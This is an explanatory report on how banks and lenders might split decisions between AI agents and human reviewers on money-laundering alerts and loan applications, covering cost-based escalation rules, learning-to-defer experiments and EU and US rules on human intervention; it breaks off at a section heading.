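The rule is a version of the reject option, which lets a system decline to decide a case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. In its simplest form, an error costs 1, declining costs d, and the system should decline when its chance of being wrong is greater than d. In the alert example, d is $50 / $5,000, which gives the same 1%. Chow's version assigns a fixed cost to declining and ignores how well the person then decides, which the factor h takes into account.

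The rule works only if p is well calibrated, meaning that about one in 100 alerts with an estimate of 1% proves suspicious. The bank can test this with random samples. Suppose it wants to be 95% sure that fewer than 1% of the alerts its agent closes are suspicious. If reviewers find no suspicious case in a sample of n alerts, the smallest sufficient n is

n = log(0.05) / log(1 − 0.01),

or 299 after rounding up. This is the simplest case of a formula that Deng uses, and a single suspicious alert in the sample would mean that the bank needs a larger one. Deng also proves that past samples alone can't guarantee the current error rate, however large they are. Launderers may have changed their methods since, so the bank has to assume some limit on how fast the rate can rise.

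The threshold also depends heavily on M, the cost of a missed case. If M were $50,000 instead of $5,000, the threshold with a perfect reviewer would fall from 1% to 0.1%. A strict limit on errors can leave few cases for the agent to decide alone. On the blockchain data, Deng's procedure let the model approve or block 81.3% of transactions alone when up to 2% of the approved ones were allowed to be illicit, but only 3.4% when that limit was 0.1%.

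### Why overall accuracy misleads

The invented bank with 100,000 customers had 1,079 alerts, of which 80 concerned launderers and 999 innocent customers. An agent that closed every alert would be 92.6% accurate but would miss every launderer.

Suppose a second agent escalates 300 of these alerts, including 76 of the 80 launderers. If escalating an innocent customer counts as an error, this agent is right about 76 launderers and 775 innocent customers, an accuracy of 78.9%. But with the costs above and a perfect reviewer, the first agent costs the bank 80 × $5,000 = $400,000, while the second costs 300 × $50 for the reviews plus 4 × $5,000 for the missed cases, or $35,000.

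The same problem arises with applications for bank accounts. In the data that Alves and colleagues used, 1.1% of applications were fraudulent, so a system that accepted everyone would be 98.9% accurate. They measured the cost of errors instead of accuracy. A bank should at least ask for the share of suspicious alerts that its agent closes and, separately, the share of innocent alerts that it escalates.

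### Suspicions that a bank already holds

The cost rule can help a bank decide which alerts a person should review, but it doesn't justify ignoring a suspicion. The duty to file a SAR begins when the bank has reason to suspect money laundering, even if filing would cost more than the expected harm.

Suppose an agent looks into the $60,000 transfer and finds that the recipient's account has also received money from a known fraud ring. If the estimated probability is still 0.8%, the cost rule with a 1% threshold would close the alert, even though the bank's file now contains a reason to suspect the customer. The bank should therefore make such findings a mandatory category, so that code sends the case to a person regardless of the score.

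A probability of 0.8% does not by itself amount to suspicion, since many ordinary customers would have a similar score. The law doesn't set a percentage at which it does, so banks have some room to choose a threshold. But they have to defend it as a reasonable way to find suspicious activity, and current staffing can't be the only reason for it.

### A worked credit example

A lender has one more option than a bank with an alert, because it can approve a loan, refuse it or send it to an underwriter. Suppose again that it earns $800 if the borrower repays and loses $6,000 if the borrower defaults, and that a review costs $60. All the figures in this example are illustrative. With a default probability of p, the expected profit is

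- 800(1 − p) − 6,000p for automatic approval,
- 0 for automatic refusal.

As before, the lender breaks even without review at p = 800 / 6,800, or about 11.8%.

A perfect reviewer approves every applicant who would repay and refuses everyone who would default, so review earns 800(1 − p) − 60. This is better than automatic approval when

800(1 − p) − 60 > 800(1 − p) − 6,000p,

which means 6,000p > 60, or p > 1%. It is better than automatic refusal when 800(1 − p) > 60, or p < 92.5%. The lender should therefore send nearly everyone to this reviewer, including applicants who will very probably default, because the few good ones among them are worth finding.

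Now suppose the reviewer stops only 20% of the defaulters and wrongly refuses 5% of the good applicants. The lender then earns $800 on 95% of the good applicants and loses $6,000 on 80% of the defaulters, so review earns

0.95 × 800(1 − p) − 0.8 × 6,000p − 60 = 700 − 5,560p.

Automatic approval earns 800 − 6,800p, so review is better than approval when 1,240p > 100, or p > 8.1%. Review is better than refusal when 5,560p < 700, or p < 12.6%. The range of p in which review is worthwhile shrinks from 1%–92.5% to about 8.1%–12.6%.

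Review is worth most at the break-even point of 11.8%, where approval and refusal both earn nothing. There it gains about $646 per application with the perfect reviewer but only $46 with the weaker one. At that point, stopping all defaulters would save an average of $706 per application, and refusing all good applicants would lose the same amount. If the reviewer stops a share s of defaulters and refuses a share w of good applicants, the gain is therefore

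706 × (s − w) − 60.

This is positive only if s − w is more than about 8.5 percentage points. A reviewer who stopped 10% of defaulters and refused 5% of good applicants would not be worth $60 at any default probability.

The example assumes the reviewer can only approve or decline the loan. An underwriter can also correct an error in the credit file or offer a smaller loan, which would make review more valuable than these figures suggest.

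### Learning to defer

The cost rule uses a single figure for the reviewer's skill, but a reviewer may be good at spotting forged payslips and poor at finding hidden debts. Learning to defer trains a system to give each case to whoever is more likely to decide it correctly. Alves and colleagues credit the method to Madras and colleagues, who in 2018 criticised the reject option for ignoring the skill of the person who receives the case.

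In the basic version, the system estimates how likely the model and each reviewer are to be right about a case. If the model's probability is higher than every reviewer's, the model decides the case. Otherwise, the case goes to the reviewer with the highest probability. For example, if the model is 70% likely to be right about an application and the best reviewer is 60% likely, the model keeps it, even though a rule based only on low confidence might have escalated it. If the model is 95% likely to be right and a specialist is 99% likely, the specialist gets the case.

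To learn these probabilities, the system needs past cases with both the correct answer and the reviewers' decisions. Many methods require every reviewer's decision on every training case, but banks seldom have this data because usually only one analyst handles each alert.

Some methods also train the model and the allocation together, so that the model can concentrate on the cases it will keep. Alves and colleagues argue against this for real operations, because if several reviewers are away, the model has to decide cases that its training neglected.

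### Allocating cases to a limited staff

The basic version also doesn't account for reviewers' limited time, so it sends every case to one analyst if she is better than the model and all her colleagues at everything.

Suppose 1,000 alerts a day are above the 1% threshold, but the analysts can review only 400 properly. If each missed case costs the same and the reviewers are equally good, the bank prevents the most loss by reviewing the 400 alerts with the highest probabilities. If the last of these has a probability of 4%, a perfect reviewer prevents an average loss of 0.04 × $5,000 = $200 on it. Reviewing the next alert would be worth nearly as much and would cost only $50, which is a reason to hire more analysts.

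When reviewers have different strengths, the system also has to plan ahead. Suppose Anna correctly judges 95% of suspected forgeries and 90% of suspected hidden debts, while Ben correctly judges 90% of the forgeries and 60% of the debts. Each has time for one more case. A suspected forgery arrives first, followed by a suspected hidden debt. If the system gives Anna the forgery because she is better at those, Ben gets the debt, and they make 1.55 correct decisions on average. If it gives Ben the forgery and Anna the debt, they make 1.80.

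Researchers at Feedzai, which sells fraud-prevention software, have tested such allocation on fraud alerts. Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023), in *FiFAR*, started with a public set of one million synthetic bank account applications generated from anonymised real ones. They simulated 50 fraud analysts by flipping the correct answers with a probability that depended on the application and the analyst. Some analysts relied heavily on the model's score, some looked at only a few facts, and some were biased against older applicants. The researchers created 300 scenarios by varying the number of cases people could take, the share of analysts who were absent and the types of analyst on the team.

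The study compared the model alone with three ways of using the analysts. The simplest method declined the 5% of applications with the highest fraud scores, gave the next highest to randomly chosen analysts until their time ran out, and accepted the rest. The other two methods predicted each analyst's errors and used the predictions to match cases to analysts, either one case at a time or across a whole batch.

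When the team included all types of analyst, the simplest method did best. The model alone had an error score of 918, where a missed fraud counts as 1. The simple method reduced this to between 746 and 768, and the two matching methods only to between 765 and 790. Alves and colleagues suggest that the data contained too few frauds to predict the analysts' errors well. Batch matching did better than the simple method when the team had only analysts who followed the model, looked at few facts or were biased, perhaps because such people are easier to predict.

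Raising the limit on the share of applications the simple method could send to people from 20% to 50% reduced the average cost only from about 757 to 754, before counting the analysts' extra time. This fits the cost rule, since applications further down the ranking were less likely to be fraudulent. The analysts' independence mattered more than the amount of review. The simple method's cost was about 815 with a team that mostly followed the model's score, compared with about 738 with a team of standard analysts.

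In the 2024 study, Alves and colleagues tested a more developed method called DeCCaF (deferral under cost and capacity constraints). It works in three steps:

1. A model estimates the probability that an application is fraudulent.
2. A second model estimates the probability that each analyst would judge it correctly. It learns from past cases that only one analyst has decided, and the training gives missed frauds more weight than wrongful refusals.
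3. A solver allocates a whole batch of cases at once to get the most correct decisions, within a limit for each analyst.

Alves and colleagues used nine synthetic analysts and only those applications that a first model had flagged. They varied the number of alerts and the relative cost of a missed fraud and a wrongful refusal. The table gives the results for their middle setting, in which a missed fraud cost about 17.5 times as much. Costs are per 100 alerts, with a missed fraud counting as 1.

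| Who decides the alerts | When 5% of honest applications raise an alert | When 15% do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the system refuses them all | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| The model alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Model and analysts, at random | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Model and analysts, by an earlier learning method | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Model and analysts, by DeCCaF | 3.4 | 3.19 |

DeCCaF did significantly better than both random allocation and the earlier method in five of the six settings. Alves and colleagues report an average saving of 8.4%, which is roughly the difference between DeCCaF and the earlier method. In the sixth setting, which had few alerts and a very small penalty for wrongful refusals, DeCCaF did no better than random allocation.

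The experiment's results are about which analyst should get which case. They don't show how many cases should go to people, because the design gave the model and each of the nine analysts about a tenth of the alerts, so people decided around 90% under every method. The results also depend on simulated analysts whom the researchers designed to be better, on average, than refusing everyone.

A system like this can also skew the data it learns from. Once it sends Anna only hard cases, the bank no longer knows how she does on easy ones, and her results will look worse than her colleagues'. *Human-AI Collaborative Decision-Making* (2022), an earlier critique from Feedzai, warned that learning-to-defer methods cannot be trained on such partial, non-random data. Alves and colleagues propose occasionally giving each analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would help the bank retrain the system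 and appraise analysts fairly.

Feedzai (2025) has since released the FiFAR data and OpenL2D, software for simulating analysts. Other researchers have added more realistic constraints. *PixSim* cites methods that allocate a limited number of human reviews as cases arrive, as well as FALCON, which models analysts' fatigue. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds the option of paying for more information, such as details of the customer's device, before a case is decided. Its test used data on online payments, but three statistical models with different fees stood in for human experts. A bank would need records of its own analysts' decisions before it could expect similar savings.

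### What the cost rule leaves out

The rule counts only the costs that the bank enters. In the credit example, the bank enters $800 in lost profit for wrongly refusing a good applicant, but nothing for the applicant's loss. Yet a wrongful refusal can leave a person without a bank account or access to credit, as Alves and colleagues point out in the FiFAR study.

Suppose each good applicant who is refused loses $2,000, and the lender counts this loss as its own cost. Refusal then has an expected cost of 2,000(1 − p), so automatic approval is better than refusal up to a default probability of 31.8% instead of 11.8%. The weaker reviewer becomes worth using between about 14.9% and 34.9%, which doesn't overlap with the previous range. Counting the harm to borrowers who take on debts they can't repay would lower these figures.

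In AML, the $50 for a review covers the analyst's time but not the innocent customer's delayed payment. The cost of a missed case is even harder to estimate, because it could include a fine and the harm to victims of a crime that the bank may know nothing about. It also varies from case to case. Among the payments that the model approved in Deng's test on European card payments, fraud made up about three times as large a share by value as by number, a difference that a single average for M would have hidden.

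Feedzai's researchers had no measured costs either. They started with a target, to catch as much fraud as possible while wrongly flagging 5% of honest applicants, and worked out the costs it implied. In the FiFAR study, the model met the target by declining applications with a fraud score above 0.051. If that score is treated as a probability, this cut-off is best only if a wrongful refusal costs about 5.4% as much as a missed fraud (0.051 / 0.949).

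A bank can examine its own threshold in the same way. If it lets an agent close alerts with less than a 3% chance of being suspicious, pays $50 for a review and has reviewers who catch half of the suspicious cases, it is valuing a missed case at 50 / (0.03 × 0.5), or about $3,300. Managers may be able to tell that this figure is too low even if they could not name the right one.

The rule also doesn't account for who bears the errors. In the FiFAR experiment, the model alone wrongly refused applicants aged 50 or over about three times as often as younger ones. Adding the full team of analysts by the simple method reduced the total cost but raised this ratio to about 3.4. With only the biased analysts, the ratio was higher, between 4.3 and 5.3, but the total cost was even lower, at 712 to 736. The lowest cost in the published results, 682, also came from the biased team. These analysts were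 simulated, but a lender that chose its reviewers by cost alone would have picked them. To prevent that, the lender would have to measure wrongful refusals separately for each age group and limit the difference between groups, even if total costs rise.

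## The case for a human decision in every consequential case

Under the cost rule, the bank sends a case to a person only when it expects the review to save more than it costs. Many European lawmakers, judges and campaigners believe a person should take part in consequential decisions, such as refusing a loan or closing an account, even if the bank saves nothing by it, and EU law partly requires this. They are not concerned with an agent that collects payslips or searches a company register.

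### Why a person should decide

Someone whose bank closes their account may be unable to receive wages or pay rent, and a refused loan can also do serious harm. Supporters of human review argue that the risk of such harm entitles the customer to have a person consider the case.

The customer may also know something that isn't in any file. Suppose a lender's agent is about to refuse a woman who missed three loan payments last year. She was in hospital at the time and has since paid everything, but her credit file shows only the missed payments. The agent could ask her why she missed them, but other applicants could then sway it by inventing emergencies. A human underwriter can be deceived too, but can make an exception that the policy doesn't foresee and take responsibility for it.

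Supporters want someone to be answerable in this way for every serious decision. A customer can always complain about the bank or sue it, because the bank is legally responsible for what its agent does. But supporters argue that a person who must justify a refusal will take more care over it. As early as 1992, the European Commission warned in its notes on a draft of the EU's first data protection directive that the output of sophisticated software can look so objective that a human decision-maker gives it too much weight and abdicates responsibility.

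Some banks hold the same position. Osman Saçarçelik, who heads global anti-money-laundering standards at Commerzbank, a large German bank, told Ifrim (2026) in September 2026 that language models are most useful for preparatory work, such as research and drafting policies. He said experts must still check the output and "remain accountable for the decisions". He added that supervisors increasingly ask how a bank produced a result and where a person oversaw it, so a lower rate of false alerts won't satisfy them. In Sterling (2024), *Principle agreement will strengthen trust in AI*, a staff representative at Commerzbank says of its AI principles that "at the end of such a process there is always human control". The bank agreed those principles with its works council to protect employees, so they give customers no rights.

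Human control also remains important at other German banks and insurers that use agents, according to a study reported in IT Finanzmagazin's *Finanzinstitute setzen bei Agentic AI auf menschliche Kontrolle* (2026). But Commerzbank plans to cut 3,000 jobs, about 8% of its workforce, and to have agents support entire processes, including customer identity checks, according to Computer Weekly's *Commerzbank to cut 3,000 jobs as it 'leverages AI even more'*. The bank hasn't said how many of those jobs involve checking cases. If many do, the remaining staff will have to review more of the agents' work in the same time.

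### A ban with exceptions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The article covers ordinary code as well as language models, so it applies to a knock-out rule that declines applicants without human involvement.

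Article 22 allows automated decisions only when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must let the applicant obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

A lender can therefore comply in two ways. It can have an underwriter decide before a refusal takes effect, so the decision is not solely automated and the article doesn't apply. Or it can let the agent refuse the loan under one of the exceptions and offer a review afterwards to anyone who asks. Lawyers disagree about when an automated decision is "necessary" for a contract, as the contract exception requires, since a lender could nearly always hire more underwriters. The EU's data protection authorities, in guidelines they revised in 2018, interpret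 the word narrowly but accept that the volume of cases can make routine human involvement impractical.

Article 22 probably covers favourable decisions too. The 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced allowed an automated decision about a contract if it gave the person what they had asked for. The GDPR has no such clause, and an approved loan has legal effects. Still, few borrowers will contest a loan they applied for. The article protects only individuals, so a company that applies for a loan can't rely on it.

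### When a lender follows somebody else's score

A lender might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign every refusal, even if the employee always follows a credit bureau's score. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar loophole in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A bank had refused a loan to a German woman after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, said the details were a trade secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

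The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges reasoned that the woman would have no effective protection if only the bank's final step counted, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing. They also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies even if the person never invokes it.

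The judgment matters for AI agents because an agent's recommendation can influence a decision as much as a score does. If a lender's underwriters almost always follow recommendations bought from another company, that company may be making the decision in the legal sense. If the lender runs the agent itself, a court can ask directly whether the underwriter had any real part in the decision.

### The right to an explanation

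A customer can contest a decision effectively only if they know what it was based on. In case C-203/22, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit information firm, had rated her insufficiently creditworthy using an automated assessment. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm had actually applied to her data.

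The court suggested that it may be enough to explain a decision by telling people how a change in their data would have changed the result. A lender could say, for example, that the applicant would have passed with €200 less in monthly debt payments. A mathematical formula is not enough, because most people can't use it, and a long description of every step is not enough either. If the firm claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

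A lender that uses scores and fixed rules can explain a refusal fairly easily, since it can change one figure and run the calculation again to see whether the result changes. A language model can write a fluent explanation that has little to do with why the application was refused. That explanation would not describe the procedure actually applied, so a lender that uses an agent needs a record of the data, rules and scores behind each decision.

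### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The new wording would have listed the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also have made clear that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the Commission's proposal gave up a prohibition with limited exceptions. Under a prohibition, the lender must show that an exception applies before it automates a refusal, and the proposed wording would have made this much easier to show.

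The member states have moved away from the proposal. Their delegates received the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) in February, and EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of the first compromise dropped the change to Article 22. A second compromise text followed in April. The existing article remains in force unless the Council and the European Parliament agree to amend it.

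### Review on request for consumer loans

The new Consumer Credit Directive, Directive 2023/2225, gives consumers the right to ask for human intervention whenever a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess whether they can repay, even if the decision wasn't solely automated. The lender must then explain the assessment clearly, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, and let the consumer express a view. If the consumer asks, the lender must also review the assessment and the decision. When it refuses a loan, it must tell the applicant about the automated processing and the right to a human assessment.

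This right applies even if an underwriter made the original decision with the help of a score. But the directive doesn't require a person to review the case before the decision, so an agent may refuse the loan as long as the GDPR allows it. A borrower who received a smaller loan than she asked for could presumably use the right too, since it isn't limited to refusals.

The European Union's directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages. It also covers larger loans for renovating a home if the home isn't security for the loan. Member states may exempt overrunning from the article that contains the right to human intervention. Overrunning is when a bank lets a customer go beyond the available balance or agreed overdraft.

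A directive has to become national law before consumers can rely on it fully against a private lender. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 Article 48* (2023) gave member states until 20 November 2025 to pass their laws and requires them to apply these from 20 November 2026. Many were late. According to CNA's *EU infringements against Cyprus on tax and consumer credit agreements*, the Commission sent formal letters to 23 of the 27 member states for not reporting full transposition:

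- Germany's bill dates from September 2025 and was still before parliament in spring 2026, as JD Supra's *Buy Now, Pay Later* reports.
- Ireland had not published its law by about May 2026, according to the law firm A&L Goodbody.
- France received a letter, but Vixio's *Mapping EU Legislation* lists it as having fully transposed the directive in September 2025. A letter therefore doesn't prove that a country has no law in place.

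Where a national law is late, borrowers still have their rights under the GDPR, which applies directly. Whether or not the law is late, the old directive continues to govern loan agreements made before 20 November 2026 (Bandini, 2023, *European Union*).

### Human intervention in anti-money-laundering decisions

The Anti-Money Laundering Regulation applies from July 2027 and needs no national legislation. Paragraph 5 of the European Union's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024) allows banks to make decisions with automated processes or AI systems, on three conditions.

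The systems may use only data that the bank obtained through due diligence, the checks it must carry out on customers. A bank can enforce this condition with a hard limit on which databases its agent can open.

Certain decisions also need "meaningful human intervention to ensure the accuracy and appropriateness of such a decision". They are decisions to

- start a relationship with a customer, or refuse to start or continue one;
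- carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, which is a one-off transaction for someone who isn't a regular customer;
- increase or reduce the due diligence that the bank applies to a customer.

Finally, customers may get an explanation of a decision and challenge it, except when it concerns a report of suspicion to the authorities, which must stay secret.

The list is unusually broad because it includes favourable decisions. A person has to take part when the bank accepts a customer or relaxes its checks, presumably because accepting a launderer harms others. Customers don't have to request this. The article doesn't explicitly require the person to act before the decision takes effect, but it is hard to ensure that a decision is accurate after the bank has carried it out.

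This could be expensive for a bank that opens accounts online. If it accepts 1,000 customers a day automatically and a person spends five minutes reviewing each, the reviews take about 83 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than ten employees. The bank might prefer to check a random 5%, but then 95% of the decisions would involve no person, which is hard to reconcile with a rule about "any decision" of this kind. Courts have not interpreted the article yet.

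### The AI Act's rules on oversight

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but not those that assess companies' credit. It exempts systems that detect financial fraud, and its list of high-risk uses doesn't include banks' monitoring for money laundering. A lender's agent may therefore be high-risk when it assesses an applicant's ability to repay, while a separate tool that looks for forged payslips is not.

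Article 14 requires the developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. The lender must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

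None of this requires a person to review each credit application. Supervisors who monitor an agent and can stop it may be enough, whether it approves or refuses loans. A separate article gives people the right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system seriously affects them in a way they consider harmful, but not the right to a new decision.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that EU legislators agreed on a new timeline in May and that the duties for credit assessment now start on 2 December 2027.

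| Rule | What it covers | When a person takes part | Favourable decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person | Before the decision, or on request afterwards under the contract and consent exceptions | Probably covered |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Assessments of consumers that involve automated processing | On request, usually after the decision | Not excluded |
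| Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, Article 76(5) | Accepting, refusing or dropping customers, one-off transactions and changes in due diligence | In every listed decision, without a request and probably before it takes effect | Covered |
| AI Act Article 14 | High-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness | While the system is in use, but not necessarily in each case | Covered, because the duty applies to the whole system |

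### What makes intervention meaningful

Article 76 doesn't define meaningful human intervention. The closest guidance is in the EU data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines, which explain when human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies an automated result without any real influence on it, the decision still counts as solely automated. When a customer asks for a review, the reviewer should also consider any new information the customer provides.

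The UK's data protection regulator went further in guidance it published when British law still had the same rule. It said that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output. The bank therefore needs evidence of what its employee did, beyond putting their name on a refusal.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard in April 2023 to Uber, which had shut several drivers out of its app for suspected fraud. Uber said its employees had examined the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown that their involvement was more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied. A bank that closes accounts because of automated fraud or money-laundering alerts could also have to show that its human review was more than symbolic.

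An underwriter who wants to refuse the woman with three missed payments therefore needs to see her credit file and application as well as the agent's summary. The underwriter also needs enough time to read them and the power to approve the loan without being penalised for disagreeing with the agent. If the case involves facts that only the applicant knows, such as her stay in hospital, the underwriter needs to be able to contact her, because those facts aren't in the file.

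### A refused loan

If the agent refuses the woman's application for a €10,000 loan on its own, the lender needs an exception under Article 22. Under the contract exception, for example, she can explain her illness, contest the result and ask for a person to reconsider it. If an underwriter has already reviewed the case properly, Article 22 gives her no further right against the lender. The Consumer Credit Directive still gives her rights, once her country has transposed it, because automated processing played a part in the assessment.

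A review on request can bring in facts that aren't in the file, but it helps only people who ask for one. Some refused applicants won't understand the notice, and others will try another lender instead. Those who do ask may not be the ones the agent treated most unfairly. Supporters of human decisions therefore have a reason to want a person involved before the refusal, even where the law requires only a review afterwards.

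### A closed alert

Suppose an agent looks into a customer's unexplained transfer of €60,000, decides that the money came from a house sale and closes the alert. The decision doesn't change the customer's position, so Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't seem to apply. The Consumer Credit Directive doesn't apply, and the AI Act doesn't class this monitoring as high-risk. Article 76(5) of the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation doesn't mention closing alerts.

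The article seems to let the agent close an alert alone but require human intervention to put the customer under closer watch, because this increases due diligence. Its awkward wording could also be read more broadly, so that closing any alert counts as a decision to maintain the relationship and needs human intervention. This reading seems less natural because a bank doesn't normally reconsider whether to keep a customer every time a false alert comes up.

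These rules therefore give the least protection against missed cases. They mainly give rights to the bank's customer, who gains when an alert is wrongly closed, while the victims of the crime have no part in the process. A bank that wants a person to approve every closure has to make that its own policy. Its general duties to monitor customers and report suspicions still apply whether an agent or an analyst closes the alert.

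If the agent finds grounds for suspicion instead, the regulation makes the bank's compliance officer responsible for submitting the report.

### A closed account

If the bank wants to close the customer's account because of its suspicion, Article 76(5) clearly requires meaningful human intervention. The reviewer should check whether the evidence concerns the right person and how serious it is. Article 76 also requires banks that use data about crimes to have procedures that distinguish allegations, investigations, proceedings and convictions. An agent that finds a news story about an investigation must not record the investigation as a conviction, and the reviewer has to be able to open the story and check.

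The customer can normally ask why the bank closed the account and challenge the decision. But if the closure followed a report to the authorities, the bank can't reveal the report, and its explanation may be too vague for the customer to answer. He might have a contract of sale that explains the €60,000 but never learn that the bank doubted where the money came from. The bank can reduce this risk by asking for proof of the money's source as part of its ordinary due diligence before it decides. After that, the reviewer may be the only person who can notice a mistake.

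The protection is weaker if the bank keeps the account open but blocks a payment. Article 76(5) covers a refused transaction only when it is occasional, so it doesn't name payments by regular customers. Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply if an agent blocked the payment on its own and this seriously affected the customer, for example because they needed the money for rent.

### When review becomes a formality

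Critics object that a person who sees hundreds of recommendations will soon approve them without thinking. The customer then waits longer for the same decision, and the bank can blame an employee for an error she had little chance of catching. Experiments on how well people catch a machine's mistakes partly support this objection.

Supporters accept that this happens, and the guidelines against token involvement exist because of it. Supporters want banks to improve the review, whereas under the cost rule a bank would send fewer cases to a reviewer who catches few errors. If a customer is entitled to a human decision, having poor reviewers doesn't excuse the bank from providing one.

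The first step in improving the review is to give reviewers enough time. If a lender's agent proposes 4,000 refusals a year and each takes 15 minutes to review properly, the lender needs 1,000 hours of reviewers' time, or 125 eight-hour days. If it provides only 25 days, reviewers have three minutes per case, and the lender knows in advance that they can't read the files.

Reviewers also need to be free to disagree. A manager who questions staff only when they depart from the agent's recommendation teaches them to agree with it. Saçarçelik told Ifrim that banks need a culture in which people challenge AI output instead of deferring to it. He also recommends running a new system in shadow mode, where it processes real cases without affecting them and the bank compares its output with staff decisions. Staff decide before seeing the system's answers, so the bank learns how often the two differ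 when nobody is under pressure to agree.

Finally, the lender should record each override, meaning each time a reviewer rejects the agent's recommendation, along with the reasons and evidence. A low number of overrides can result from a good agent or from careless reviewers. To tell which, the lender can have experienced underwriters decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the agent's recommendation. Suppose they recheck 200 of the 4,000 proposed refusals and find that 10, or 5%, were wrong. Then about 200 of the 4,000 were probably wrong, and even allowing for chance in the sample, the true number is unlikely to be much below 100. If the regular reviewers overturned only 12 of the 4,000, they missed most of the mistakes, which is evidence that the human review is largely a formality.

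## The case for automatic decisions with human review of exceptions

A lender with 25 days of reviewers' time can give each of 4,000 proposed refusals three minutes, or give 800 of them 15 minutes each and let the agent decide the other 3,200. Supporters of the second option want the agent to decide routine cases alone and a person to decide only the exceptions, which are the cases that trigger escalation.

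### What a second look adds to a routine file

In the earlier credit example, the lender earns $800 on a good loan and loses $6,000 on a bad one. If it automatically approves an applicant with a 3% default probability, it expects to earn $596. If it first pays $60 for the weaker of the two reviewers, who stops 20% of defaulters and wrongly refuses 5% of good applicants, it expects to earn only $533. At such a low risk, review loses money even before the fee, because refusing good applicants costs the lender about $39 per application on average, while stopping defaulters saves it $36. The applicant also waits longer and may be refused by mistake.

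The case for automatic decisions is stronger for small loans. According to a World Bank Group note cited by the business news site EnterpriseAM, deciding each personal or small-business loan by hand can use up much of what the lender earns on it. For example, a lender that expects to make $40 on a $500 loan would lose money if it spent $60 on a review. If the law required that review, the lender would probably stop offering such loans, and most of the people who lost access would have low incomes.

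Supporters also argue that software treats similar applicants alike, which Earnest's underwriters allegedly failed to do. This argument is stronger for fixed rules and scores than for AI agents, because a language model can give different answers for the same file or for two files that differ only in wording.

Machine-learning models can also reduce both mistaken refusals and loans to people who can't repay, according to FinRegLab (2026), a research organisation. This is a stronger argument for using better models than for removing human approval, because a lender could use the models and still have a person approve every loan.

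### Lenders that decide without people

Upstart, a US company whose models assess loan applications for banks and credit unions, reported in 2025 that more than 90% of its loans were fully automated. For a personal loan, "fully automated" means that Upstart needed no human involvement between the first rate request and the payout.

The figure is a percentage of loans made, not of applications. If 1,000 people apply and 200 receive loans, 184 of them automatically, the share is 92%, whatever happened to the other 800. Upstart also relies on predictive models rather than language-model agents, so its record shows that a lender can automate most of its approvals, but not how well an agent would decide.

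EnterpriseAM reported in autumn 2026 that Klivvr, an Egyptian financial technology company, expects to let AI agents make underwriting decisions soon without any human approval. There are no results yet to judge this plan by.

Ahmed Abaza, who runs the Egyptian software company Synapse Analytics, told EnterpriseAM that its clients approve up to five times more customers than before, with 40% fewer bad loans. He also said that banks that once approved about 10,000 people a month may end up approving 10,000 a day. Abaza sells the software, and neither claim comes with a comparison that would separate the software's effect from other changes at the banks.

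Todd Wilcox, who heads HSBC in Egypt, was more cautious. He said that AI without good governance and accountability "simply leads to making bad decisions faster". He also thought it would be hard to tell depositors that a bank had failed because of its AI model. That second concern applies to loans large enough to endanger a bank, which a hard limit on loan size would keep away from an agent.

There is less evidence on money-laundering alerts. No named bank seems to have published its own results from letting agents close alerts alone.

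### US law requires reasons for a refusal but no human decision

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender denies credit, it must give its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them.

The regulation does not require a person to make the decision. Its official commentary covers both refusals based on a score alone and refusals by an underwriter who reviews the remaining applications. The reasons given for a refusal must be factors that the model scored in the first case and factors that the underwriter considered in the second.

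The requirement still limits what an agent may do. *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026) quotes Peter Idziak, a lawyer who advises mortgage companies, as saying that a lender "can't just say 'The AI said so.'" An agent's account of why it refused an application may be unreliable. In a safer design, the agent gathers and checks the facts, and a score or fixed rules produce the refusal without needing a person to decide the case.

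### What US bank supervisors expect

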